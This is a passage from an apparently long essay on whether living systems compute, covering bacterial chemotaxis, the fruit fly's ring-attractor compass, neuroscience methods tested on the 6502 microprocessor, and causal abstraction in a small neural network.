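In their 2024 study, Mattingly and colleagues investigated why the cells get so little information. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued in 1977 that bacteria sense almost as well as physics allows, given that molecules arrive at random. Mattingly and colleagues report that roughly 120,000 molecules a second reach the cell's sensor at an aspartate concentration of one micromolar. Yet CheA's activity carries only about 1 per cent of the information in those arrivals in shallow gradients, and about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient they considered. Most of the noise comes from the cell's own chemistry.

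This may not harm the cell much. The maximum speed grows with the square root of the information, so a hundred times as much information would raise it at most tenfold. Endres reports that in simulations an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster than a real one. He adds that noise may help cells spread out when food is patchy. Because the results rely mainly on information theory, he would also like them tested with detailed simulations of the chemistry.

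The information rate doesn't depend on how anyone labels the cell's states, but it does depend on which signal the researchers choose. Mattingly and colleagues had good reason to choose s, since in their model the best possible response depends only on its current value. This assumes that the cell's task is to climb towards higher concentrations. They point out that evolution may also have favoured cells that stay near a peak of concentration once they reach one. If so, part of the apparent inefficiency may come from judging the cells on only one of their tasks.

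Energy also limits sensing. In 2012, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab calculated how much energy a simple circuit of two proteins needs to estimate a concentration. The circuit has to keep erasing old readings to make room for new ones, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for that. They found that the circuit can't gain any information about the concentration without consuming energy, and that gaining more information takes more energy. The circuit needs this energy whether or not anyone regards the proteins as computing. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that better sensing might take more resources than it is worth to *E. coli*.

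### Who uses the result

These measurements don't directly settle whether the bacterium computes, because philosophers and scientists set different conditions for computing. In *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms* (2017), Horsman, Kendon and colleagues take the theory that a computer needs a user and apply it to living things. If the only user is a biologist who describes the cell from outside, the cell doesn't compute any more than Putnam's rock does. They therefore look for signs that the cell itself uses a representation.

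Horsman and colleagues propose arbitrariness as the sign that something is more than a physical process. A process is arbitrary in this sense if other substances could carry the same message and produce the same behaviour. If it needs a particular substance because of what that substance is, it is only a physical process. They find this arbitrariness by comparing species. *E. coli* responds to amino acids and sugars, while *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* uses a related system to find acids such as acetate, and combines this with a measure of the nutrients already inside it. In *Bacillus subtilis*, CheY with phosphate attached keeps the cell swimming, whereas in *E. coli* it makes the cell tumble.

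Horsman and colleagues give photosynthesis as an example of a process that fails the test. When light strikes a leaf, its energy passes through a series of molecules to the place where the leaf stores it. Physicists have modelled this as a quantum walk, a process that can find short paths faster than a random search, and some concluded that the leaf was computing the shortest path. Horsman and colleagues reply that the energy itself has to arrive, so it doesn't stand for anything else.

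But they admit that different carriers could also deliver the energy in photosynthesis, so it isn't enough that a carrier could be replaced. The difference is in what the replacement must do. A replacement carrier in a leaf must deliver the energy, while a replacement for CheY need only let the motors respond to how much of it there is. A flow of protons powers the motors, and CheY only affects which way they turn. The attractant doesn't have to supply energy either. In their 2021 experiments, Mattingly and colleagues used a modified form of aspartate that *E. coli* can't use as food, and the cells still swam towards it.

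Horsman and colleagues conclude only that the bacterium sends signals within itself, and leave open how much processing would count as computing. Stepney and Kendon (2020) go further in *The representational entity in physical computing*. They say the bacterium is both a computer and its own user, because it encodes the problem "if there is food, move towards it" in one chemical and reads the answer from another. They add that if CheY stopped binding to the motor, the species would have to evolve a replacement, just as engineers would change a faulty device rather than the theory.

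For simplicity, they describe the motor as off until the cell detects food, but real motors keep turning and only change direction. The simplification matters because on any one run the cell has so little information that its answer to whether there is more food in that direction would be little better than a guess. A calculator that was right 56 per cent of the time would fail their requirement that the physical result match the abstract one closely enough. Their case is more convincing if the cell is computing how often to tumble, because small errors then average out over many runs.

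### Parts of a cell as observers

Bongard and Levin (2023) argue in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* that anything is a computer to the degree that treating it as one lets an observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions do, and that experiments can settle how far this is so. They reject the idea that there is a single correct answer to whether living things are computers. This is a version of the instrumental view. In the experiment on CheR, the chemical description did at least as well as the computational one. The limit on climbing speed favours the computational description, because the limit applies to any swimmer that runs and tumbles, whatever its chemistry.

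Bongard and Levin can also explain why a computational description might suit something nobody engineered, because they allow parts of an organism to be observers. A part that responds to its neighbours as if they were computing does well if this gives the organism an adaptive advantage. They call it "polycomputing" when the same material provides different results to different observers in the same place at the same time. CheA's activity seems to be an example, since it serves the motors as an estimate of whether conditions are improving and serves CheB as the error that goes into the running total.

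Bongard and Levin conclude that computing unavoidably depends on the observer. But if the observers are the motor and CheB, how each responds to CheA's activity is a fact about the cell, just as the responses of the central zone's neighbours were facts about the locust. Whether the responses help the cell survive is also a fact. So for cells, Bongard and Levin's view is closer to the realist's than it first appears.

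The same can't be said when the observers are people. Bongard and Levin don't count combustion engines as computers because nobody has yet found a way to get computation out of them, and they would count them if somebody did. An engine could therefore become a computer without changing, which is also the flaw in demanding a tested theory of the tank of water.

### A function and a replaceable material

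Chemotaxis has the kind of function that the mechanistic account requires, since it gives bacteria an advantage over undirected swimming when food is unevenly spread. The account doesn't require CheY to represent food, though *Counting with Cilia* points out that a system that meets the account's conditions can still process meaningful information.

The account's other requirement, that different materials could carry out the same rule, is harder to meet. Proteins work by fitting one another, so a biologist can't replace CheY with a voltage or a gear and expect the motor to respond. Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Biological computation*, adapts the account by requiring only that the vehicles, the things being processed, be "medium-flexible", meaning that a limited range of other materials could do the same job. Her example is blood, which varies in exact composition between species and between people,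 but a transfusion from another species would almost certainly be disastrous.

Kirkpatrick calls this condition stricter because it allows fewer substitutes, but it is easier to meet, since a vehicle needs only a few possible substitutes instead of many. The heart meets it, although philosophers often use it as an example of something whose function is not to compute. Kirkpatrick estimates that the heart has about as much computing power as a slug. She also requires a rule that takes inputs and internal states to outputs, actions and new internal states, and the rule must branch, as in "if this happens, do that". *E. coli* easily meets these requirements, with attractant as input, methyl groups as internal states and tumbling as the action.

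She also says that, strictly speaking, computing is a property of a model of a system, so one model of a cell might compute while another model of the same cell doesn't. Many realists would find this hard to accept, since they think whether a cell computes depends on the cell itself.

For a biologist, the practical difference between the three approaches is which experiments they call for. The table applies them to *E. coli*.

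| Approach | What to measure | What would count against computing |
|---|---|---|
| Horsman and colleagues | Whether a different molecule can carry the signal and produce the same behaviour | The motor needs CheY for its energy or as raw material |
| Bongard and Levin | Whether a computational model predicts and controls swimming better than its rivals | A purely chemical model does as well or better |
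| The mechanistic account | Whether the pathway helps cells survive by processing signals, and which properties of CheY affect the motor | Cells without the pathway do equally well in gradients, or the result depends on features of CheY that the rule leaves out |

### Genes, flytraps and slime moulds

Biologists have compared the chemistry of cells with logic circuits for decades. *The biological microprocessor, or how to build a computer with biological parts* traces the idea to the 1960s, when Sugita likened concentrations to logical values and chemical interactions to wires. A standard example is the group of genes that lets *E. coli* digest lactose. The cell uses them heavily only when lactose is present and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce. As textbooks describe it, this resembles a logic gate with two inputs.

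IPTG, the chemical that Alon and colleagues used to control CheR, comes from research on these genes. Like lactose, it switches them on, but the cell can't digest it. Like chemotaxis, the switch therefore passes Horsman and colleagues' test, because the cell responds to a substance that carries the signal without being food. The switch also has an obvious function, to keep the cell from making enzymes it can't use.

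Measurements only partly supported the description of the genes as a gate. In 2003 Yaakov Setty, Uri Alon and colleagues measured how active the genes were under about a hundred combinations of IPTG and a chemical that signals a lack of glucose. They found four levels of activity instead of two, in a pattern somewhere between AND and OR. Like Shagrir's three-band device, the genes can be described as either gate depending on the thresholds chosen, but the cell's behaviour depends on all four levels. On Bongard and Levin's view, a model with four levels is the better computational description because it predicts more.

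The genetic code is a simpler case. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and small molecules called transfer RNAs match each triplet to an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Horsman and colleagues count this as signalling because the match is arbitrary. The triplet TGA, for instance, normally marks the end of a protein, but it stands for the amino acid tryptophan in vertebrate mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. Kirkpatrick counts the ribosome, the structure where this matching happens, as computing.

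The Venus flytrap has no neurons, but its leaves carry electrical signals. Its trap shuts when something touches the hairs inside it twice within about half a minute, so a single raindrop usually won't close it. Each touch releases calcium into the leaf's cells, and the level then falls slowly. A second touch soon afterwards adds enough calcium to cross the threshold for closing. The calcium serves as a memory that fades, like the ripples in the bucket, but here a part of the same organism reads it. A brush can trigger the trap as easily as an insect's legs can, so the signal is distinct from the food. Counting also clearly benefits the plant, because closing uses energy. Kirkpatrick rates its computing power as about that of a lobster ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells. However, a chemical model that tracks calcium might predict the closing just as well as a description in terms of counting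 does. If so, Bongard and Levin's test would not support calling the plant a computer.

Slime moulds are harder to judge. *Physarum* is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, and researchers have used it to find short routes through mazes. Horsman and colleagues treat this as people using an organism as a computer, which leaves open whether the mould computes the route for itself. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker while the others wither, so the network shrinks towards short connections between food sources. The same fluid carries the nutrients that the network exists to deliver, so by Horsman and colleagues' test, the flow looks more like energy moving through a leaf than like a signal.

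The mould's movements are a better candidate. It leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and tends to avoid places that already have slime. Chris Reid and colleagues showed in 2012 that this helps it escape from a U-shaped trap between it and its food. When they covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that the trail no longer showed where the mould had been, far fewer moulds reached the food. The slime acts as a memory outside the cell. Its location seems to matter more than its chemical make-up, but a stricter test would be to replace it with another repellent along the same path and see whether the mould still gets out.

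## The neurons that track which way a fly is facing

A fruit fly walking in the dark can sense how fast it is turning, but to know which way it is facing, it has to add up all its turns since it last saw a landmark. For example, a fly that turns right at 30 degrees a second for two seconds, then left at 10 degrees a second for three, has turned 30 degrees to the right overall. Mathematicians call this integration, and it is the opposite of what *E. coli* does when it measures how fast something is changing.

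A small group of neurons in the middle of the fly's brain keeps a running total of the fly's turns. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain how rats know their heading had described a circuit that could do this. Biologists could therefore compare the theory with the fly's brain piece by piece, and some pieces didn't match.

### A bump on a ring

Rats have head-direction cells, neurons that each fire most when the animal faces one particular direction, even in the dark. In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a circuit that could produce this firing, and Kechen Zhang developed a similar idea in 1996. The neurons can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Each one excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round, so activity gathers into a single bump whose position gives the heading. Other neurons, which respond to turning, push the bump round the circle.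 Theorists call this network a ring attractor, because its activity settles into a bump somewhere on the ring.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a version simple enough to work through by hand. It has N neurons, and neuron j prefers the direction θⱼ. Its input hⱼ changes according to

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c.

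Here φ(hₖ) is the activity of neuron k, which equals its input hₖ, or zero if hₖ is negative. J_I is a negative number that sets how strongly all the neurons inhibit one another, and J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar preferences excite one another. Finally, v is the turning signal, c is a constant input to every neuron, and τ sets how quickly the neurons respond.

Suppose six neurons prefer 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, and J_E is 4, J_I is −3 and c is 2. If the neurons at 300, 0 and 60 degrees have activities of 1, 2 and 1 and the others are silent, the bump is centred on 0. The inhibition is −3 × 4/6, or −2, which cancels the constant input. The cosine term then gives the neuron at 0 an input of 2 and the neurons on either side an input of 1. The other three get negative inputs and stay silent. Each neuron's input therefore keeps its activity the same, so the bump stays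 in place.

When the animal turns, the sine term raises the activity of the neuron at 60 degrees and lowers that of the neuron at 300. Suppose each changes by 0.1 every tenth of a second. After half a second, the neurons at 300, 0 and 60 degrees have activities of 0.5, 2 and 1.5, and the centre of the bump is at about 16 degrees. After a second the activities are 0, 2 and 2, and the centre is at 30 degrees, halfway between the neurons at 0 and 60. A turning signal twice as strong would move it there in half a second. If the animal stops after the first half-second, the activities 0.5, 2 and 1.5 also sustain themselves, so the network keeps a record of the new heading.

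### The bump in the fly

In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman reported a bump like this in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain (*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*). Each of the neurons they studied, now called compass neurons, has its branches in one of 16 wedges of the doughnut. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and the picture on a screen around the fly moved as it turned the ball. The neurons contained a protein that glowed when they were active.

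In all 15 flies the glow formed a single bump, on average about 82 degrees wide, which moved around the ring as the fly turned. A complicated scene and a scene with two identical stripes each produced one bump of nearly the same width, so the ring wasn't simply a picture of what the fly saw. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors built up. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes continued to mark the fly's heading for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the glowing protein could account for.

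These recordings left open whether the compass neurons were copying a bump that another part of the brain maintained. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* by using light to switch on compass neurons at a chosen place. As the artificial bump grew, the original one faded away. When they turned off the light, the artificial bump settled to a natural size and stayed put for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. If the strongest group of neurons merely silenced the rest, the bump should instead sometimes have vanished and reappeared at a random distant place.

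Kim and colleagues put the circuit into a state it would not otherwise have been in, and from there it behaved as the rule predicted. There was no evidence of this sort for Putnam's rock.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that move the bump. They form two sets, which take the bump from the compass neurons and send it back to a slightly different part of the ring, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other, which moves the bump round the ring. In ten flies walking in darkness, the difference in activity between the two sets had an average correlation of 0.65 with turning speed. The arrangement closely resembles the one Skaggs and colleagues had proposed for rats. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017)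 reports that the heading signal can't track the fly properly in the dark without these neurons, and that stimulating them moves the signal by predictable amounts.

### Predictions that failed

Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of ring model. In the global model, every neuron affects every other according to a cosine curve, as in the six-neuron example. In the local model, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else. Under the global model, a more distant light would have to be stronger to make the bump jump to it. In the experiment, moving the bump 180 degrees took about as much laser power as moving it 90 degrees, which favours the local model. So the global model, which is the easiest to work through by hand, is wrong about the fly's connections, though it correctly explains how a ring can integrate.

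The circuit didn't always integrate either. When tethered flies flew in darkness instead of walking, the bump persisted but seldom followed their turns. Kim and colleagues suggest that tethering may have deprived the flies of signals from their halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. If so, the ring was receiving the wrong input, and the failure is weak evidence about the ring itself.

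The fly's small number of neurons was another problem, because theorists had assumed that a ring needs a great many to hold any heading. For example, if J_E in the six-neuron network is lowered from 4 to 3, any difference between the activities of the two outer neurons shrinks by about a fifth in each response time, so a bump at 16 degrees slides back to 0. According to Noorman and colleagues, the bump in a small network should drift to a few particular headings when the animal stops, fail to move during slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones. They looked for all three signs in flies walking in darkness, and several flies showed none of them. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since Seelig and Jayaraman had found that the bump failed to track very small or slow turns.

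Noorman and colleagues then proved that a small ring can hold every heading if J_E has exactly the right value. For N neurons there are N − 3 such values, which for six neurons are 12, 4 and 2.4. Four neurons are enough. But these small networks are sensitive to noise and need fine tuning. In the case of adaptation, experiments on *E. coli* gave evidence against fine tuning. Noorman and colleagues don't know whether the fly's circuit relies on it. They suggest that properties of individual neurons, which their model omits, may explain why the fly's bump drifts less than the model predicts.

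Biologists have since mapped the circuit's connections with electron microscopes. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) reports wiring patterns that theorists had expected, including some suited to keeping track of the heading in darkness and updating it during turns. But *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* notes that earlier models relied on simplified circuits that don't fit the wiring diagrams, and offers a new model that does.

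A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or quickly neurons respond, so *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) simulates the circuit with 400 combinations of six unknown quantities. The real wiring scored 0.88 for holding a heading and 0.95 for integrating. Shuffling the connections of the shifting neurons lowered the scores to 0.70 and 0.60, and more thorough rewiring lowered them to below 0.29 and 0.02. But for integration, the real wiring clearly beat the milder shuffles in just under half of the plausible combinations. The direction in which the bump moved distinguished the real wiring from the shuffles better, because about half of the shuffled circuits that integrated moved it the wrong way.

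*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares the circuit across four flies, and across versions of the same fly's circuit that differ in a single reconstruction step. The versions had similar numbers of neurons (409 to 434) but very different numbers of connections (15,440 to 28,942). Reconstruction differences were about as large as the differences between flies, and large enough to break models trained on the circuit. A model that works with only one version of the diagram may therefore reflect the software that produced that diagram.

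### Egan's view: the circuit computes an integral

Researchers who study the fly agree that the ring of neurons adds up the fly's turns. Philosophers disagree about what makes this a computation and whether the fly's heading is part of the computation.

For Egan, a computational description of the ring says that it computes a mathematical function, integration, by mapping turning signals to the function's inputs and positions of the bump to its outputs. She says the physical states then represent those inputs and outputs, which she calls their mathematical content, but only as a trivial consequence of naming the function. She treats the claim that the bump represents the fly's heading as a gloss that helps us see why integrating is useful to a fly. The function is the same whatever the circuit is for and wherever it operates.

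The experiments offer her some support, because the flies weren't really turning. Their heads were fixed, and the ball turned beneath their feet. The bump tracked a heading in a virtual world, and when the screen was dark there wasn't even a virtual world. The circuit still integrated a turning signal, so the same mathematical description applied.

The position of the bump doesn't mean north or south in itself, either. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* explains that the angle between the bump and a landmark differs from fly to fly and can change within one fly. Shifting every label on the ring by 40 degrees leaves the rule for turning unchanged. But unlike a logic gate, the fly contains something that fixes the labels, so the investigator doesn't choose them. The fly's visual neurons learn which part of the ring goes with which view.

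A bath is a problem for Egan's view. The water level in a bath with straight sides is the integral of the flow from the tap, so mapping flow to the input of integration and level to its output fits the bath as well as a similar mapping fits the fly. Egan can answer that integration explains no cognitive ability in the bath, whereas in the fly it explains how the animal keeps its bearings. This is a good reason to be more interested in the fly, but it isn't a difference in the function computed.

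### Shagrir's view: the circuit mirrors the world

Shagrir would exclude the bath because its water level represents nothing. On his view, a computing system must represent things and mirror a relation between them, and the formal structure it implements must have the same mathematical form as that relation. A film projector's frames represent scenes, but the projector would run the same way if the frames were reordered, so its operation doesn't mirror any relation between the scenes.

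His main example, the brainstem network that turns eye speed into eye position, also stores that position. People can hold their eyes still at any angle for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, usually drifting less than one degree a second. When this memory is damaged, the eyes slide back to a resting point. According to the leading model, the network has a line of stable states, like the fly's ring cut open and straightened out, and each state stands for one eye position. Distances along the line match distances between eye positions, so the states for 10 and 20 degrees are as far apart as the states for 20 and 30.

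Shagrir thinks neuroscientists rely on mirroring to discover what a circuit computes. David Robinson and others found neurons whose activity followed eye speed and others whose activity followed eye position. Because position is the integral of speed, they concluded that a network between the two sets of neurons integrates. This follows only if the brain's function has the same form as the relation between speed and position in the world, and Shagrir says researchers treat that assumption as obvious. Researchers reason the same way about animals that find their way home without landmarks, and expect integration to happen somewhere in the brain even if it is spread over several regions.

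Shagrir's point about method is persuasive, but it shows only that mirroring is a good guide to computations, not that mirroring makes something a computation. Biologists working on the fly could check the assumption because they recorded both the turning signal and the bump directly. When the two didn't match, as in tethered flight, they looked for a fault in the input. Shagrir can also accommodate flies on a ball, since he allows the target to be imaginary or hypothetical. That makes his condition easier to meet, and Egan can still ask what an imaginary heading adds to the integral.

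In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers briefly stimulated the neurons that shift the bump while a fly was walking steadily in one direction, and the bump jumped. Soon afterwards, the fly typically turned in the direction that moved the bump back, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to its original position. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* identifies cells that seem to store the direction the fly wants to go, for comparison with the compass. So the fly uses the bump's position as its heading, however an observer describes it.

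Egan could describe all this without mentioning heading, by saying that some neurons make the fly turn until the bump reaches a certain place. But this wiring is useful to a fly only because that place corresponds to a direction in its surroundings. Shagrir makes that correspondence part of the computation, while Egan makes it part of the explanation of why the computation helps. They can agree on every fact about the fly, including that its steering depends on the bump, which is true however they describe it.

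### Maley's view: the brain as an analog computer

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, also holds that computing requires representation, but he adds a condition about how the system handles its representations. Writing 86 on a blackboard and then rubbing out the top half of each digit changes a representation but computes nothing. For Maley, a device computes when a mechanism changes the property that does the representing and responds only to that property. A digital computer might represent 86 with eight voltages, each either high or low, in the pattern 01010110. An analog computer might represent it with a single voltage of 86 volts. Heating either machine's circuits with a hair dryer also changes them, but that doesn't count as computing.

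Maley thinks that brains are probably analog computers, in which one quantity stands for another by growing and shrinking with it. His example is a moth whose ear sends nerve impulses more often as the calls of a hunting bat get louder. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it flies erratically or folds its wings and drops.

The fly's compass fits this description well. The neurons that push the bump fire faster during faster turns in their preferred direction, and the angle of the bump represents the direction the fly is facing. The ring has only 16 wedges, but Maley allows analog quantities to change in steps. He also says that lifts, deadbolts and light switches go through the states of simple automata but don't compute, because their states represent nothing. By that standard, the motorised light switch isn't a computer unless somebody uses it to count.

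Maley presents these conditions as empirical, so the claim that brains compute would be false if brains had no representations, or if the mechanisms that changed those representations responded to other properties. He concedes that neuroscientists don't always mean the same thing by "representation", and measuring a firing rate won't persuade someone who denies that it represents anything.

His other condition is harder to apply to living tissue. The Transmitter's *Completely new learning mechanism drives navigation in fruit flies* describes research on octopamine, a chemical signal that alters the connections between the fly's visual cells and its compass, which anchors the compass to what the fly sees. Octopamine doesn't stand for a direction, but the compass couldn't stay aligned without responding to it. Maley could say that octopamine adjusts the mechanism and isn't something the mechanism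 processes, as when a technician recalibrates an analog computer. But a brain makes these adjustments to itself while it is running.

### Whether the living material matters

Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks philosophers of computation leave out details like octopamine. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), she objects to the claim that any suitable material could carry most of the brain's signals. Digital engineers deliberately ignore most of a circuit's physical properties, so that only high and low voltages matter. This lets the same program run on many machines, but leaves unused much of what the material could do. She argues that evolution favours brains that get the most out of their energy, and that they can do this only by exploiting the particular properties of cells and molecules at particular scales. On her view, a computer simulation will therefore always omit something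 that matters to how a brain works. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she concludes that processing of the digital kind, which doesn't depend on its material, will not have evolved.

Anderson and Piccinini reply that she has shown only that every implementation depends on its material, which nobody denies. A Morse code message is the same whether it travels by lamp or by wire, though each needs its own equipment. Likewise, many different physical devices can integrate. Independence from the material is a feature of anything that different materials could carry out, not a strategy that a brain might waste energy by adopting. They add that engineers already build chips modelled on neurons, which perform some tasks with much less energy than ordinary digital processors.

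Williams's distinction in *Two senses of medium independence* helps explain why this exchange doesn't settle much. "Abstract" can describe something mathematical, which has no material at all, or an account of a physical thing that leaves out some details. Integration is abstract in the mathematical sense, so Anderson and Piccinini are right that it needs no particular material. Chirimuuta's objection concerns the other sense. She doubts that an account of the brain can leave out the details of cells and still explain what the brain does.

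Experiments could partly answer this second question for the fly. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* (Pabst, Gkanias and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the locust's compass uses a single map of all 360 degrees and that chemical modulators carry the turning signal, unlike in models of the fly. If this is right, the two insects integrate turns by different means. But both use neurons, so a stronger test would be to replace the fly's ring with a chip that receives the same turning signals and drives the same steering neurons. If the fly then walked as straight as before, the details of the cells wouldn't matter to this ability. If it drifted more, the missing properties that Noorman and colleagues suspect might be the reason.

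### Models that are not quite true

Michael Kirchhoff, who denies that idealised models can be literally true, draws a stronger conclusion from the differences between models and brains. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that people who say the brain itself computes the model's function mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the brain. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the brain from the model must translate facts about the model into true statements about the brain.

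Egan replies that her mapping is the translation, since it specifies which physical states go with which inputs and outputs. She adds that every theory has to leave out some circumstances to apply to more than one place and time.

The research on the fly's compass supports both sides, on different points. The cosine model isn't literally true of the fly, because the model's pattern of connections failed Kim and colleagues' test, and no fly has the perfectly even wiring that the equation assumes. But the claim that the bump's position is approximately the integral of the turning signal doesn't depend on that equation. Seelig and Jayaraman could measure how accurate the claim was by comparing the bump with the fly's turns on the ball.

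Saying "approximately" leaves a difficulty, because a circuit can come close to more than one function. A damaged eye-movement network that slides back towards its resting point keeps a fading total, in which old movements count for less than recent ones. Over a tenth of a second, a fading total and a true integral may be impossible to tell apart, but over half a minute they are very different. If a total fades by 5 per cent a second, only about a fifth of a turn made 30 seconds earlier remains. The fly's long pauses in darkness are therefore better evidence that the ring integrates than its quick turns are, because a ring that quickly lost its record of old turns could not have kept its heading for so long.

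## A microprocessor and a trained network

Biologists who believe they have found an integrator in the fly's brain have no manual to check, but they can try their methods on a machine that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer.

Jonas and Kording worked on a simulation of the chip. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out from the pictures how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A program could then calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old Atari games. No neuroscientist has data this complete about any brain. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders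 and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by finding out what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others, and some mattered to only one. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, for any program that needs it, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude from these results that the 6502 contains Donkey Kong transistors.

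Jonas and Kording also measured how often each transistor switched on for each brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at some brightnesses than at others, as some neurons in the visual system do. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they examined had no direct part in setting the brightness. The differences probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

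Analyzing the chip's wiring gave mixed results. Other researchers had used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types according to their connections. It picked out those that hold a bit between ticks of the clock and those that control three of the registers, the small stores where the chip keeps numbers it is working on. But the 6502 has only one physical type of transistor, and knowing these groups does little to explain how the chip works. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that checks whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, the register that collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

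Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One followed the chip's clock, and another its switching between reading and writing memory. Neuroscientists who found such matches in a brain would usually take them as a sign that the brain uses those signals. The chip does use them, but the matches reveal little about how it processes anything.

Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead to the description of the chip that engineering students learn, but none did. In that description, the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two registers, the chip sends their contents to an arithmetic unit and stores the sum. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, which is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

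They suggest several reasons. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a missing transistor can stop it in many ways. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They simulated only the start of each game, so the simulation left out much of what the chip can do. Their methods also didn't look for levels of organisation.

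### In the chip or in the blueprint

Wolpert and Korbel call the mapping that engineers choose in advance a "computational blueprint". Perhaps the neuroscientists' methods missed the adder because it exists only in the blueprint, and the chip itself contains nothing but voltages.

Visual6502 is strong evidence against the view that computing is only a useful way of describing a physical system. The team recovered a microprocessor's circuit from photographs of the chip, and the recovered circuit ran video games. The function of a smaller circuit can be tested directly. A one-digit binary adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column and returns a digit and a new carry. Anyone who can set three wires to high or low and read two others can test all eight combinations.

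A one-digit binary adder is still an adder if we swap which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0, although the same swap turns an AND gate into an OR gate. Suppose high voltages count as 1, and the adder is given 1 + 1 with no incoming carry. It gives the digit 0 and an outgoing carry of 1. If we swap the symbols on every wire, the same voltages represent 0 + 0 with an incoming carry of 1, giving the digit 1 and no outgoing carry, which is also correct. The other input combinations also give correct sums after the swap.

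The 6502 also responds to instruction codes that its designers never listed in the manual, and programmers found out what these do by trying them. One loads the same number into two registers at once. This was true of the chip before anyone had written it down, although we can tell only from the blueprint that the designers didn't intend it.

The blueprint gives an engineer a good idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording think that someone who guessed the right structure could test it reasonably easily. Someone who understands binary numbers could search the 6502 for an adder, but someone who had never heard of them would have no reason to try those eight combinations.

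### Matching an algorithm to a network

Artificial neural networks consist of many artificial neurons, similar to the perceptron that read the ripples in the tank of water. Engineers design the layout, but training sets the weights, so researchers have no blueprint for what the network does with its inputs and often start with a guess. They can, however, read and change every number in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what would remain to be explained if scientists had this kind of access to brains.

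Their answer relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when two descriptions at different levels of detail describe the same causes and effects. To apply it, a researcher matches each variable in an algorithm to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if changing any of these parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change someone makes to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The condition resembles Wolpert and Korbel's, but it must also hold when someone interferes with the system while it is running.

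Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of symbols and answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. People and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have so far failed to. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

A small network adapted from Geiger and colleagues' example does the same task. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and its first four neurons are

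h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The same goes for h₃ and h₄ and the second pair. Writing p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network calculates

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q),

and the answer is yes unless y is above zero.

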